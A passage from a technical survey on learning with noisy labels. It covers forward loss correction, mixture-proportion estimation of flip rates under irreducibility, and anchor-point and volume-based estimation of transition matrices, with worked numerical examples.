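-ln(0.3m + 0.9(1 - m))

where m is the model's probability for the positive class. This is lowest at m = 0. The target in the push is always below m, so the push always points down, and it is merely weaker than without correction. Forward correction slows the memorisation of a wrong label without stopping it.

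A network that fits a single label ends up certain of the class most likely to have produced it, which is the class with the largest entry in the label's column of T. In the example, the column for recorded negatives contains 0.3 and 0.9, and the column for recorded positives contains 0.7 and 0.1. The largest entry in each column belongs to the recorded class, so a network that memorises its labels reproduces all 2,000 wrong ones with or without the correction. With two classes, this always happens when the flip rates sum to less than 1. Under symmetric noise, it happens with any number of classes, as long as the recorded class is still the most likely source of its own label.

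With three or more classes and uneven noise, the outcome can differ. Feng and colleagues construct a matrix in which 45% of birds but only 40% of dogs have the label "dog". A memorising network with forward correction then calls every record labelled "dog" a bird. By the same rule, it calls every record labelled "cat" a dog, and it never predicts "cat". If the classes are equally common, it is right for 43% of the records, against 41% without correction.

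Memorisation also makes the model's probabilities unreliable. The network assigns a probability near 1 to every prediction, but under 40% symmetric noise about 60% of them are correct.

### Why accuracy peaks first

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) report in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* that networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. In that early stage the model still averages over similar records, and the correction depends on that averaging.

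Feng and colleagues attribute the early lead to inputs where the most likely recorded class differs from the most likely clean class. In the 10,000 records, these are the inputs with a clean posterior between 0.5 and 0.667. But under symmetric noise the two classes are always the same, so by this argument the probabilities should improve but the accuracy should not. The lead there seems more likely to come from the weaker push towards wrong labels, which delays memorisation.

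A separate experiment tested the early stage by training only a linear classifier on a frozen, pretrained network, which leaves little room to memorise. Forward correction then beat uncorrected training in accuracy, especially at high noise rates, and its probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning closer to the true frequencies.

They also point out that a noisy label can never carry more information than a clean one about which of several candidate models is true. In the 10,000 records, a recorded label carries about 0.30 bits about the true class, compared with 1 bit for a clean label. This loss affects every method equally, so it cannot explain why forward correction in particular fails.

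### Where the argument depends on simplifications

The proof of the collapse assumes a training set that contains every possible input exactly once. Real training sets omit most inputs, and a network's prediction for a new image depends on how it generalises from the images it has seen. The accuracy formula is an approximation that holds best when inputs nearly determine their class. For symmetric noise, it gives a memorising network an accuracy of about one minus the noise rate, or about 20% when 80% of the labels are wrong.

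Other experiments also found that accuracy declined, but not as far. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also gave forward correction the exact matrix on CIFAR-10. With 80% symmetric noise, it scored 68.4% after 200 passes and 72.0% with early stopping. With 50% noise, it scored 89.1% and 90.0%. Toner and Storkey measured 75.1% with forward correction and 59.9% without it at 40% symmetric noise. There is therefore strong evidence that an exact matrix does not prevent overfitting, but forward correction may lose its entire benefit only after very long training.

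Feng and colleagues conclude that the failure is not fundamentally a problem of estimating T. This holds for the late decline, but estimation errors can still greatly reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 test with 60% of labels moved to a similar class, Patrini and colleagues scored 68.4% with the exact matrix and 15.9% with an estimated one. Feng and colleagues' theory excludes that case because it assumes that each true class is recorded correctly more often than as any other single class. In that test, a memorising network would gain from the correction, since it would predict the most likely true class for each label and be right for 60% of the training records instead of 40%.

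### Comparison with sample selection

The main alternative to loss correction is *sample selection*, which tries to find the wrong labels and discard them. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses the fact that correctly labelled examples tend to have lower losses early in training. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all examples and treats the low-loss group as clean. It discards the labels of the remaining examples but keeps their images in training, with labels guessed by the networks. Two networks train side by side, and each sorts the data for the other, because a network that sorted its own data would reinforce its mistakes.

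Feng and colleagues compare such methods with forward correction. The table shows some of their results, in percent. Clothing1M is a set of a million shop photographs with labels from the web, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 50% | 80% | 90% | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 69.03 |
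| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 69.84 |
| Mixup alone | 95.6 | 87.1 | 71.6 | 52.2 | 71.29 |
| Forward, mixup, frozen pretrained network | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 61.85 |
| Forward, mixup, trainable pretrained network | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 72.24 |
| DivideMix | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 74.76 |

The top two rows are weak evidence that forward correction is worthless under symmetric noise. The Clothing1M figure for forward correction is the one Patrini and colleagues published. They estimated the matrix from 50,000 images with both web and curated labels, so it was not exact. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier paper for each rival method, but do not say whether they reran these methods on CIFAR-10 or which matrix the forward row is based on. By their own formula, a network that had memorised its labels would not score 63% at 80% noise, so the top rows cannot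 show the collapse. Zhang and colleagues, with the exact matrix, got 5 to 9 points more from forward correction at 50% and 80% noise.

Pretraining and data mixing brought large gains. Pretraining uses images without labels, so label noise cannot affect it. With the pretrained network frozen, accuracy hardly fell as the noise rose, and at 90% noise it exceeded DivideMix's by 6.5 points. On Clothing1M, however, the frozen version scored below uncorrected training. The trainable version did better there and at low noise. Feng and colleagues call these results fully competitive with sample selection, which is generous, since DivideMix leads at every other noise level in the table and on Clothing1M.

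It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the correction. Mixup alone matched the trainable version at 20% noise and came within two points at 50%. The comparison does not include pretraining and mixup without correction, so it does not isolate the correction's effect.

### Ways to prevent memorisation

Toner and Storkey had described the overfitting in 2023 and proposed a remedy based on the training loss. If the labels contain random errors, even a perfect model has an average loss above zero on them, and a training loss below that level is a sign of memorisation. For two classes with 40% symmetric noise, the perfect model's loss is 0.673, but the training loss can fall to 0.511 under forward correction. For the 10,000 records, if every input determines its class, the corresponding figures are 0.468 and 0.206.

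Toner and Storkey's method sets a floor under the loss. When the average loss of a batch falls below the floor, training reverses direction until the loss is back above it. They compute the floor from the overall share of wrong labels, as if the noise were symmetric. For the 10,000 records this gives 0.500, which is slightly too high. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the floor raised the accuracy of forward correction from 75.1% to 82.2%. The calculation assumes that inputs almost determine their class, and Toner and Storkey warn that it may not suit medical data.

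Zhang and colleagues accept Feng and colleagues' diagnosis and add a second training signal. When the likeliest class under the reverse posterior differs from the recorded label, this signal pushes the model towards the likeliest class, with a strength proportional to the gap between the two leading classes. For the record labelled negative with a 57% chance of being truly positive, the gap is 0.57 - 0.43 = 0.14, so the push is weak. If the model gave the positive class 0.95, the gap would be 0.73. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, the added signal raised accuracy from 68.4% to 75.4%, and from 66.7% to 71.6% with an estimated matrix. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) also starts from forward correction, then repairs the recorded labels by blending them with the trained model's predictions.

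Collecting several labels per example addresses the cause more directly. Feng and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image between one and ten noisy labels and compared forward correction, using the exact matrix, with a perfect selector that kept only the correct labels. Forward correction's accuracy rose steadily with the number of labels and approached the selector's, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

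The 10,000 records show why this works. Suppose that each input determines its class, that labels err independently, and that the network fits the labels of each record exactly. With or without correction, 20% of the records end up in the wrong class with one label each, and 12% with three. With nine labels, the figure is 5.0% without correction and 1.7% with it, because the share of positive labels is precise enough for a cut at 0.4 to beat a cut at 0.5. The calculation depends on independent errors. If nine annotators all misread the same blurry X-ray, the last eight labels add little to the first.

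## Estimating noise rates as mixture proportions

Backward correction, forward correction and class weights all need the flip rates, which analysts rarely know. One family of methods infers them from the recorded labels by estimating how much of one recorded class is contained in the other. This is a case of *mixture proportion estimation*, which uses a sample from a mixture and a sample from one of its components to estimate that component's share of the mixture.

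Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied how to estimate mixture proportions from a sample of normal items and an unlabelled sample that mixes normal and unusual ones. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, applied this to label noise, extending a 2013 conference paper by Scott, Blanchard and Handy.

### Each recorded class as a mixture

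The 4,000 recorded positives in the running example include 500 true negatives, or 12.5%. The 6,000 recorded negatives include 1,500 true positives, or 25%. Class-conditional flips ignore the input, so the 500 stray negatives are a random sample of all true negatives, and the 1,500 stray positives are a random sample of all true positives. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of inputs in the two true classes, and F₊ and F₋ those in the two recorded classes. Then

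F₊ = 0.875 P₊ + 0.125 P₋

F₋ = 0.25 P₊ + 0.75 P₋

The shares 0.125 and 0.25 are *contamination rates*, the chances that an example with a given recorded label is mislabeled, whereas a flip rate is the chance that an example of a given true class is mislabeled.

Neither equation is a mixture proportion problem yet, because the analyst has no pure sample of P₊ or P₋. Blanchard and colleagues get around this by eliminating one true class from each equation. Solving the second equation for P₋ and substituting the result into the first gives the first line below, and the same steps in the other direction give the second:

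F₊ = 0.833 P₊ + 0.167 F₋

F₋ = 0.714 P₋ + 0.286 F₊

Each line now has only one distribution without a sample. The proportion to estimate in the first line is the share of the recorded-negative distribution in the recorded-positive distribution, and in the second line it is the reverse.

### The maximal proportion

The *maximal proportion* of F₋ in F₊ is the largest weight κ that F₋ could have as a component of F₊. If F₋ has weight κ in F₊, any set of inputs that holds 9% of F₋ must hold at least 9% × κ of F₊. The ratio F₊(S)/F₋(S) is therefore an upper bound on κ for every set S with F₋(S) > 0, and the maximal proportion is the smallest of these ratios.

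Suppose 600 of the true negatives are sharp X-rays of healthy lungs, a kind that patients with pneumonia never produce. On average, 60 of them are recorded as positive and 540 as negative. They make up 1.5% of the recorded positives and 9% of the recorded negatives, so the ratio of the positive share to the negative share is 0.167. Any set that also contains true positives has a higher ratio. In a region with 600 true positives and no true negatives, an average of 180 are recorded as negative and 420 as positive. They make up 3% of the recorded negatives and 10.5% of the recorded positives, so the ratio of the negative share to the positive share is 0.286.

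The same numbers can be read from a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of recorded positives above each threshold of a classifier against the share of recorded negatives above it. The maximal proportion of F₋ in F₊ is the smallest slope of any line from a point on the best possible curve to the top right corner, where the classifier calls everything positive. If inputs determine their class, the true rule accepts 87.5% of the recorded positives and 25% of the recorded negatives, so the line from that point to the corner has a slope of 0.125/0.75 = 0.167. Swapping the roles of the two recorded classes gives a maximal proportion of F₊ in F₋ of 0.25/0.875 = 0.286.

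Write a for 0.167 and b for 0.286. Solving back for the contamination rates gives

a(1 - b)/(1 - ab) = 0.119/0.952 = 0.125

b(1 - a)/(1 - ab) = 0.238/0.952 = 0.25

To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst then needs only to count the shares of records labelled positive (40%) and negative (60%). True negatives recorded as positive make up 0.4 × 0.125 = 5% of all records, and those recorded correctly make up 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. True negatives are therefore 50% of all records, and ρ₋ = 5/50 = 0.1. True positives recorded as negative make up 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%, and those recorded correctly make up 0.4 × 0.875 = 35%, so true positives are the other 50% and ρ₊ = 15/50 = 0.3.

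Combining these steps shows that each flip rate depends on only one of the two proportions:

ρ₋ = 0.4a / (0.6 + 0.4a)  and  ρ₊ = 0.6b / (0.4 + 0.6b)

An estimate of 0.2 for a, instead of 0.167, would raise ρ₋ from 0.1 to 0.118 and leave ρ₊ at 0.3.

The proportions also correct a classifier's measured error rates. If the test labels have the same noise, a perfect classifier appears to miss 12.5% of the positives and raise false alarms on 25% of the negatives. Blanchard and colleagues compute the true false-alarm rate as (0.25 - 0.286 × 0.875)/0.714, which is 0.

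### Irreducibility

Getting from the maximal proportion to the actual one requires an assumption, because many pairs of flip rates fit the recorded data. Blanchard and colleagues work out all the contamination rates that fit a given pair of recorded classes. In the running example, this means that the flip rate ρ₋ can be anything from 0 to 0.1 and ρ₊ anything from 0 to 0.3. No amount of data can rule out that both rates are zero, in which case every label is right and the inputs are ambiguous, each with between a 10% and a 70% chance of being positive.

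Blanchard and colleagues choose among these solutions by assuming that the true classes are *mutually irreducible*. P₊ is irreducible with respect to P₋ if it cannot be written as a mixture that gives P₋ positive weight, and mutual irreducibility requires the same of P₋ with respect to P₊. Equivalently, the clean posterior gets arbitrarily close to 0 for some inputs and to 1 for others. The assumption selects the solution with the most label noise, 0.1 and 0.3 here, and the greatest separation between the true classes.

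Two classes can overlap everywhere and still be mutually irreducible. This is true of two bell curves with the same spread and different centres, because far out on either side one becomes negligible relative to the other. If the spreads differ, the wider curve contains a share of the narrower one. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, that share is 50% when the centres coincide, 11% when they are 3 units apart and 0.1% at 6 units. So a moderate violation of irreducibility can be harmless if the classes are far enough apart.

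When irreducibility fails, the estimated noise rates are too high, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true flip rates are 0.1 for healthy lungs and 0.3 for pneumonia, and that even the clearest image of either class has a 10% chance of belonging to the other. The noisy posterior then runs from 0.16 to 0.64, which gives estimated flip rates of 0.16 and 0.36. Both are too high by 0.06, so the decision boundary stays in the right place, but a corrected model assigns a probability of 0.875 to an input whose true probability is 0.8. If only the clearest healthy images are ambiguous, the estimates are 0.16 and 0.3, and the boundary moves from a clean posterior of 0.5 to 0.55.

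Blanchard and colleagues also argue that irreducibility is the natural choice. They consider rules that take two recorded distributions and return noise rates and true classes. They require such a rule to work for every pair of distinct distributions and to treat the classes alike. Its estimated rates must change smoothly with the actual contamination, and it must return the same true classes after a little more contamination. Only the mutually irreducible solution meets all these conditions. A rule that always reports no noise fails the last one, because it would return the newly contaminated classes as the true ones.

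This is a good argument for assuming irreducibility by default, but it is no reason to think that a particular set of X-rays satisfies it. Blanchard and colleagues note that the conclusion no longer holds if the analyst gives up universality, for example by assuming that both classes are normally distributed.

### Estimation from a finite sample

With a limited number of records, the smallest ratio over all sets is hard to find because some sets will have a low ratio by chance. To correct for this, Blanchard and colleagues (2010) added a margin to the numerator, subtracted a margin from the denominator, and took the minimum over families of increasingly complex sets. The result is, with high probability, an upper bound on the maximal proportion, and it converges to that proportion whatever the distributions are.

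They also proved that no estimator can converge at a fixed rate for all distributions, so for some it is arbitrarily slow. This is because the smallest ratio may occur only in a tiny region. If just 5 of the true negatives were unmistakable, there would be a 59% chance that none of them was recorded as positive, and the observed ratio there would be 0. Larger samples help, but for any sample size the region could be small enough to cause the same problem.

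Scott (2015) proved a convergence rate under a stronger assumption, which Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari later named the *anchor set condition*. It requires a set of inputs, such as a ball, that contains some members of one class and none of the other, like the 600 sharp X-rays above. The bound on the error then shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the sample size, so going from 10,000 to 40,000 records cuts it to about 54%. The constant in front depends on the unknown distributions, so an analyst cannot use the bound to work out how many records are enough. Estimating both flip rates at this speed requires an anchor set for each class. A small anchor set also gives an attacker an easy way to distort the estimate.

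The estimator itself has little practical use. For inputs with two features and sets shaped like discs, the formula gives margins of about 0.28 for 4,000 recorded positives and 0.23 for 6,000 recorded negatives. Even if a single disc contained all the true negatives and nothing else, the estimate would be (0.125 + 0.28)/(0.75 - 0.23) = 0.77, while the true value is 0.167. Searching all the sets is also too slow. For discs and their higher-dimensional equivalents, the computation grows as the number of records raised to the number of features.

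Blanchard and colleagues therefore use the ROC curve in practice. They train a classifier on a fifth of the noisy data to tell the two recorded classes apart. On the rest, they measure the curve with exact confidence limits for each point, which are much tighter than the general margins. They then take the smallest slope from the curve to the corner. The table compares their estimated contamination rates with the true ones. The waveform data are artificial, with 1,000 records in each recorded class. The digits are handwritten 3s and 8s, with 2,000 in each class.

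| Data | True rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.098 and 0.279 |
| Waveform | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.144 and 0.059 |
| Digits | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.133 and 0.257 |
| Digits | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.163 and 0.060 |

The largest error is 0.033, and six of the eight estimates are too high, as expected from a method biased towards an upper bound. Estimating the rates from a classifier's highest and lowest scores was less accurate in the same test, though other researchers have reported better results with that approach.

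They also used data from a radiation detector, where the task is to separate neutrons from gamma rays and no pure sample of either exists. They estimated 1.0% contamination among recorded gamma rays and 6.4% among recorded neutrons. The true figures are unknown, but the higher estimate for neutrons fits the physics, since stray gamma rays are more common than stray neutrons.

### A kernel method

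Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, object that training an accurate classifier to find a single number is "too roundabout". Their method tries to reconstruct the hidden true class by subtraction, without a classifier, and looks for the point at which too much has been subtracted.

Rearranging F₊ = 0.833 P₊ + 0.167 F₋ gives P₊ = 1.2 F₊ - 0.2 F₋. In general, P₊ = λF₊ - (λ - 1)F₋, where λ = 1/(1 - κ). The region of sharp healthy X-rays holds 1.5% of the recorded positives and 9% of the recorded negatives. At λ = 1.2, the reconstructed P₊ has probability 1.8% - 1.8% = 0 there, which is correct. At λ = 1.3, the probability would be 1.95% - 2.7% = -0.75%, which is impossible. The correct λ is the largest one that gives a valid distribution.

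The method uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, to measure how far a reconstruction is from a valid distribution. For each input, it averages the similarity to all the records in a sample. These averages describe the sample's distribution, and the difference between two such descriptions gives a distance. The algorithm works as follows on the recorded positives and negatives.

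1. Start with an interval for λ from 1 to 10 and take its midpoint.
2. Just below and just above the midpoint, at λ - 0.01 and λ + 0.01, build the reconstruction by giving each of the 4,000 recorded positives a weight of λ/4,000 and each of the 6,000 recorded negatives a weight of -(λ - 1)/6,000.
3. For each of the two reconstructions, find the nearest set of weights on the same records that are all non-negative and sum to 1, and record the distance. This is a convex problem that standard software solves.
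4. Divide the difference between the two distances by 0.02 to get the slope.
5. If the slope exceeds a threshold, λ is too high, so keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise keep the upper half. Repeat until the interval is shorter than 0.04, then report κ = 1 - 1/λ.

With unlimited data, the distance is 0 up to the correct λ and rises after it. In a finite sample it starts to rise a little earlier, so the method needs a threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues apply the threshold to the slope instead of the distance, because the slope jumps almost like a step, so the result depends less on the exact threshold. They tried two thresholds. One is 1 divided by the square root of the size of the smaller sample, 0.016 here. The other is a weighted average of the slopes at the two ends of the curve, with 80% of the weight on the initial slope.

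The search halves its interval eight times, which alone can leave the reported λ off by 0.035. Near λ = 1.2, this means an error of about 0.024 in κ and 0.013 in ρ₋. Ramaswamy and colleagues keep the steps this coarse so that solver errors do not obscure the differences between distances. The table of similarities is also large, with 100 million entries for 10,000 records.

The estimate converges at a rate of 1/√n if some smooth function that the kernel can represent takes its lowest value throughout P₊ and has a higher average over F₋. An anchor set and a flexible kernel such as the Gaussian together guarantee convergence, but not at a specific rate. These results assume a suitable threshold, which the analyst has to guess in practice.

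In tests on six standard data sets, with 400 to 3,200 records, the method matched or outperformed three other methods on all but one, a set of mushroom descriptions.

### When irreducibility fails

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes three applications in which no input is certain to come from the component of interest. A detector for caesium-137 also picks up background radiation at all the same energies. A shop may want to know what share of a population will buy its product, but no customer is sure to buy. In health surveys, some people with a condition such as smoking do not report it, whatever their other characteristics. In each case, the usual methods overestimate that component's proportion.

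Their remedy requires one more quantity, s, which is the highest probability that an input in a region the analyst picks belongs to the component. The proportion is then s times the smallest ratio within that region. Irreducibility is the special case in which s is 1.

Suppose that 2,000 of a shop's 10,000 potential customers would buy. A group of 1,000 keen customers each have an 80% chance of buying, and the other 9,000 each have about a 13% chance. Keen customers make up 10% of the population and 40% of the shop's sample of past buyers. The usual estimate of the share who would buy is the smallest ratio of a group's share of the population to its share of the sample. Here that is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the estimate is 25% instead of 20%.

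The resampling method of Zhu and colleagues keeps each keen customer with probability 0.8 and keeps everyone else. About 9,800 people remain, 800 of them keen. The smallest ratio is now (800/9,800)/0.4 = 0.204, and multiplying by the share of people kept, 0.98, gives 0.2. Any existing estimator can estimate this ratio from the resampled data. The probability of keeping a record must be at least its chance of belonging to the component. If the probability is higher than necessary everywhere, some bias remains, but in the limit of large samples this bias is no greater than without resampling. Under mild conditions, the error shrinks at the same √(log n / n) rate as before.

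The same idea corrects the flip-rate estimates in the X-ray example, where the clean posterior runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If radiologists could establish those two limits, the analyst would know that clean posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to noisy ones of 0.16 and 0.64. The line through these points has a slope of 0.6 and gives the correct flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with four existing estimators on ten set-ups in which irreducibility fails. The table gives the kernel method's average absolute error on six of these set-ups. "Regrouped" is an earlier remedy by Yao and colleagues (2022), which copies the 10% of the mixture that most resembles the component into the component's sample.

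| Data | Original | Regrouped | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray spectra | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Artificial bell curves | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | 0.067 | 0.134 | 0.059 |
| Landsat | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Shuttle | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.032 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.017 |

Across all four estimators, resampling reduced the error in 38 of 40 cases, while regrouping increased it in 22. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the practical version of regrouping gives estimates that are too low when irreducibility does hold. For the bell curves, the theory implies an average bias of about 0.054 from the overlap between the components, which is close to the kernel method's original error of 0.063.

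Resampling had an advantage in the comparison because it used extra data, such as labelled examples from a related population, that the other versions did not. On the benchmark data, Zhu and colleagues also created the violation themselves by moving some positives into the other component. The results show that the correction works when its information is good, but Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, argue that analysts usually cannot get such information.

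### Recent estimators based on other assumptions

Hirose and colleagues replace irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within a true class. For example, a blood test and an image score might be independent among healthy patients and among ill ones. In a mixture of the two groups they are correlated, because ill patients score high on both.

The method combines the recorded classes as wF₊ + (1 - w)F₋ and looks for the values of w at which the two features are uncorrelated. In the running example, the share of true positives in this combination is t = 0.25 + 0.625w, and the covariance of the features is proportional to t(1 - t). The covariance is zero at w = 1.2, where the combination is purely positive, and at w = -0.4, where it is purely negative. The value 1.2 is the λ of the kernel method, and the two values together determine both flip rates. The method does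 not require any input that belongs to one class with certainty.

If the independence holds in only one class, the equation still gives that class's weight, and the analyst can use a different pair of features for the other class. The equation is quadratic, so it may have a misleading second solution, which a second pair of features can help rule out. The estimate's error is approximately normal in large samples. Its variance is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the shares of true positives in the two recorded classes (here 0.875 - 0.25). Noisier labels reduce this difference, making the estimate less precise.

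Independence within a class is a strong assumption too. If severe pneumonia raises both the blood test and the image score, the two are correlated among ill patients and the estimate is biased. But unlike irreducibility, independence can be tested on the noisy data, and Hirose and colleagues provide a test. They report that their estimators outperformed existing ones and that the test kept both kinds of error under control. When the proportions are unknown, the test has to use the estimated ones. These were chosen to make the features look uncorrelated, so the test presumably has less power against some violations.

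Another approach is to assume a form for the relationship between the classes. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, assume that the clean posterior is a logistic function of known features. For two classes, the noisy posterior is then an S-shaped curve that levels off at ρ₋ and 1 - ρ₊. Its shape in the middle determines where it levels off, even if no record lies near either end. Zhang and colleagues prove that this identifies the flip rates for any number of classes, provided no feature is a linear combination of the others.

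They fit the model by alternating two steps. The first computes the probability of each true class for every record, given its label and the current model, and the second refits a logistic regression with these probabilities as weights. The estimates converge at a rate of 1/√n, without the logarithm in Scott's bound. Both the method and this rate depend on the logistic form. If the true curve levels off for a reason other than label noise, such as images that remain ambiguous however extreme their features, the method will count this ambiguity as label noise.

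*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) makes a looser assumption of this type for data that contain only known positives and an unlabelled sample. Each feature contributes to the density ratio between the two classes through a flexible curve rather than a fixed formula, and the contributions are additive. The estimated proportion is consistent and approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can compute a confidence interval for it.

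## Estimating the transition matrix from a trained classifier

A model trained on the recorded labels can also be used to estimate the flip rates. In the 10,000 records, the noisy posterior runs from 0.1 to 0.7. If some inputs are certainly positive, they have the highest value, 0.7, so the other 30% of their labels are flipped and ρ₊ = 0.3. If some inputs are certainly negative, they have the lowest value, so ρ₋ = 0.1. An input that belongs to one class with certainty is called an *anchor point*. The analyst doesn't need to know the anchor points in advance, because they are the inputs with the highest and lowest scores.

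### The anchor-point procedure for many classes

Patrini and colleagues extended an earlier two-class version of this idea to any number of classes:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels with the ordinary loss.
2. For each class, find the input with the highest predicted probability of having that class as its recorded label.
3. Take all the predicted probabilities at that input as the class's row of T.
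4. Train again with a corrected loss that uses this matrix.

Suppose the image with the highest predicted probability for the label "cat" has probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". These three numbers become the cat row of the transition matrix. Step 2 needs no labels, so the analyst can search unlabelled images as well.

The theorem behind the procedure requires every class to have an anchor point and the network to model the noisy posterior accurately. Patrini and colleagues found the second condition harder to justify. Step 2 finds the right anchor points only if each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its column, meaning that no other class produces a label at a higher rate than the label's own class does.

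Some of Patrini and colleagues' tests break this condition. In the CIFAR-100 test with 60% noise, 60% of each class's images are relabeled as the next class in a ring of five, so the image most likely to be labeled "dolphin" shows a beaver. The procedure then gives dolphins the row that belongs to beavers, and a network trained with that matrix learns to predict the wrong class. This probably explains much of the steep drop in accuracy when they replaced the exact matrix with their estimate. On handwritten digits with 60% noise, three of the ten digits break the condition, and using the estimate lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 64.9%. With 20% noise, no digit breaks it, and both matrices gave 97.7%.

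### Where the scores mislead

The procedure copies the network's probabilities into T, so it inherits their errors. A network that has memorised its labels gives probabilities near 1, and a top score of 0.99 becomes an estimated flip rate of 0.01. Even with a good estimator, it is hard to get a probability right at a single point. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* cites a known result that, for posteriors with a basic level of smoothness and d features, the worst-case error from n examples shrinks no faster than n^(-1/(2+d)). At this rate, with 100 features, ten times as much data reduces the error by about 2%.

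Without a true anchor point, each estimated row is a blend of the true rows, weighted by the clean posterior of the chosen input. This is the failure of irreducibility from the previous section, and it makes the estimated flip rates too high. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes, where changing two entries of T by a total of 0.1 moves the most likely class from the fourth, at 30%, to the third, at 28%. The top two classes are already close under the correct matrix, at 30% and 28%, and the same error would not change the most likely class for an input with a clear favourite.

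The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Suppose the scores of the 5,000 true positives scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest will be about 0.88, which gives an estimate of 0.12 for ρ₊. The usual fix is to use a high percentile instead of the maximum. Patrini and colleagues used the 97th, which is about 0.78 here and improves the estimate to 0.22.

A fixed percentile works poorly when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the images, so the 97th percentile of the scores for "dolphin" generally falls on an image of something else. Patrini and colleagues found that the estimator performed very poorly on this dataset and went back to using the maximum. They suspected that the small number of images per class was the cause.

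### T-Revision, Dual-T and VolMinNet

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable* introduced T-Revision, which starts with the anchor-point matrix and adds a correction, ΔT, that the network learns together with its other parameters. The training loss uses importance weights computed from the model's probabilities and the revised matrix. Training stops when the error on held-out noisy labels is lowest.

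If T is exact, the weighted loss converges to the clean loss as the data grow. The paper has no such result for a learned ΔT, only the heuristic that a good matrix should make the clean loss small. Since a range of flip rates fits the same recorded data, a good fit to held-out noisy labels cannot confirm the matrix. In the paper's experiments, revision moved the matrices closer to the true ones. A student report, *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*, notes that ΔT can push matrix entries below zero, which makes some losses negative and training unstable.

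*Dual T* (2020) splits T into two factors because random flips make the noisy posterior hard to estimate. The network first assigns each record to an intermediate class. The first factor is the chance that an input of true class i is assigned to intermediate class l, which the analyst reads off the scores at the anchor points. The second is the chance that a record in intermediate class l carries the label j. The analyst can estimate it by counting, because both the intermediate class and the recorded label are known for every record.

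Dual-T helps most when the network sorts the records correctly but is overconfident. Suppose the network scores truly positive records at 0.99 and truly negative ones at 0.01, and assigns each record to its higher-scoring class. The anchor-point method then estimates both flip rates at 0.01. Dual-T also counts the labels within each assigned class. If 30% of the records assigned to the positive class have negative labels and 10% of the others have positive ones, multiplying its two factors gives flip rates of 0.31 for positives and 0.11 for negatives.

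With perfectly calibrated scores of 0.7 and 0.1, however, the same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.16, because it applies the noise twice. For the product to equal T, the anchor-point scores must match the actual chances of assignment to each class, and the recorded label must depend on the true class only through the assigned one. If the network has memorised its labels, the assigned class is always the recorded one, and Dual-T estimates almost no noise.

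VolMinNet, from *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), trains the network and the transition matrix T together, without searching for anchor points. Its loss is the forward-corrected loss on the recorded labels plus a penalty on the volume of the shape whose corners are the rows of T. The penalty is usually the logarithm of the determinant of T.

With two classes this shape is a line segment. The noisy posteriors range from 0.1 to 0.7, and the two rows of T are the endpoints of a segment that must contain this range. The segment from 0 to 1, which corresponds to no noise, also contains it. The penalty selects the shortest such segment, whose length is the determinant, 1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋ = 0.6. As under irreducibility, this is the solution with the most noise, so for two classes VolMinNet still needs inputs whose class is almost certain.

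With three classes the shape is a triangle, and the method gains an advantage over anchor points because inputs along the sides can determine the triangle even if none lies at a corner. For example, it is enough that for every ordered pair of classes, some input has a 70% chance of belonging to the first and a 30% chance of belonging to the second. In that case, the anchor-point method would estimate each row of T as a mixture of the true rows. In general, the estimate is consistent if the true shape is the only one of smallest volume that encloses the noisy posteriors, and if the network can learn those posteriors.

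*DELTA* (2025), a paper on training image generators with unreliable labels, uses the same objective and then derives the true class shares from T. In the running example, solving 0.4 = 0.7s + 0.1(1 - s) gives s = 50%, the share of examples that are truly positive.

### Counting labels

Clustering methods estimate T by comparing the recorded labels of neighbouring inputs instead of using the classifier's scores. Suppose that a record and its two nearest neighbours always share a true class, and that their labels flip independently. In the running example, 40% of the records have a positive label, 25% of the pairs have two positive labels and 17.2% of the triples have three. If the flip rates sum to less than 1, these percentages are only possible when 50% of the records are truly positive and the flip rates are 0.3 for positives and 0.1 for negatives. The triples are needed because the first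 two percentages give only two equations for three unknowns.

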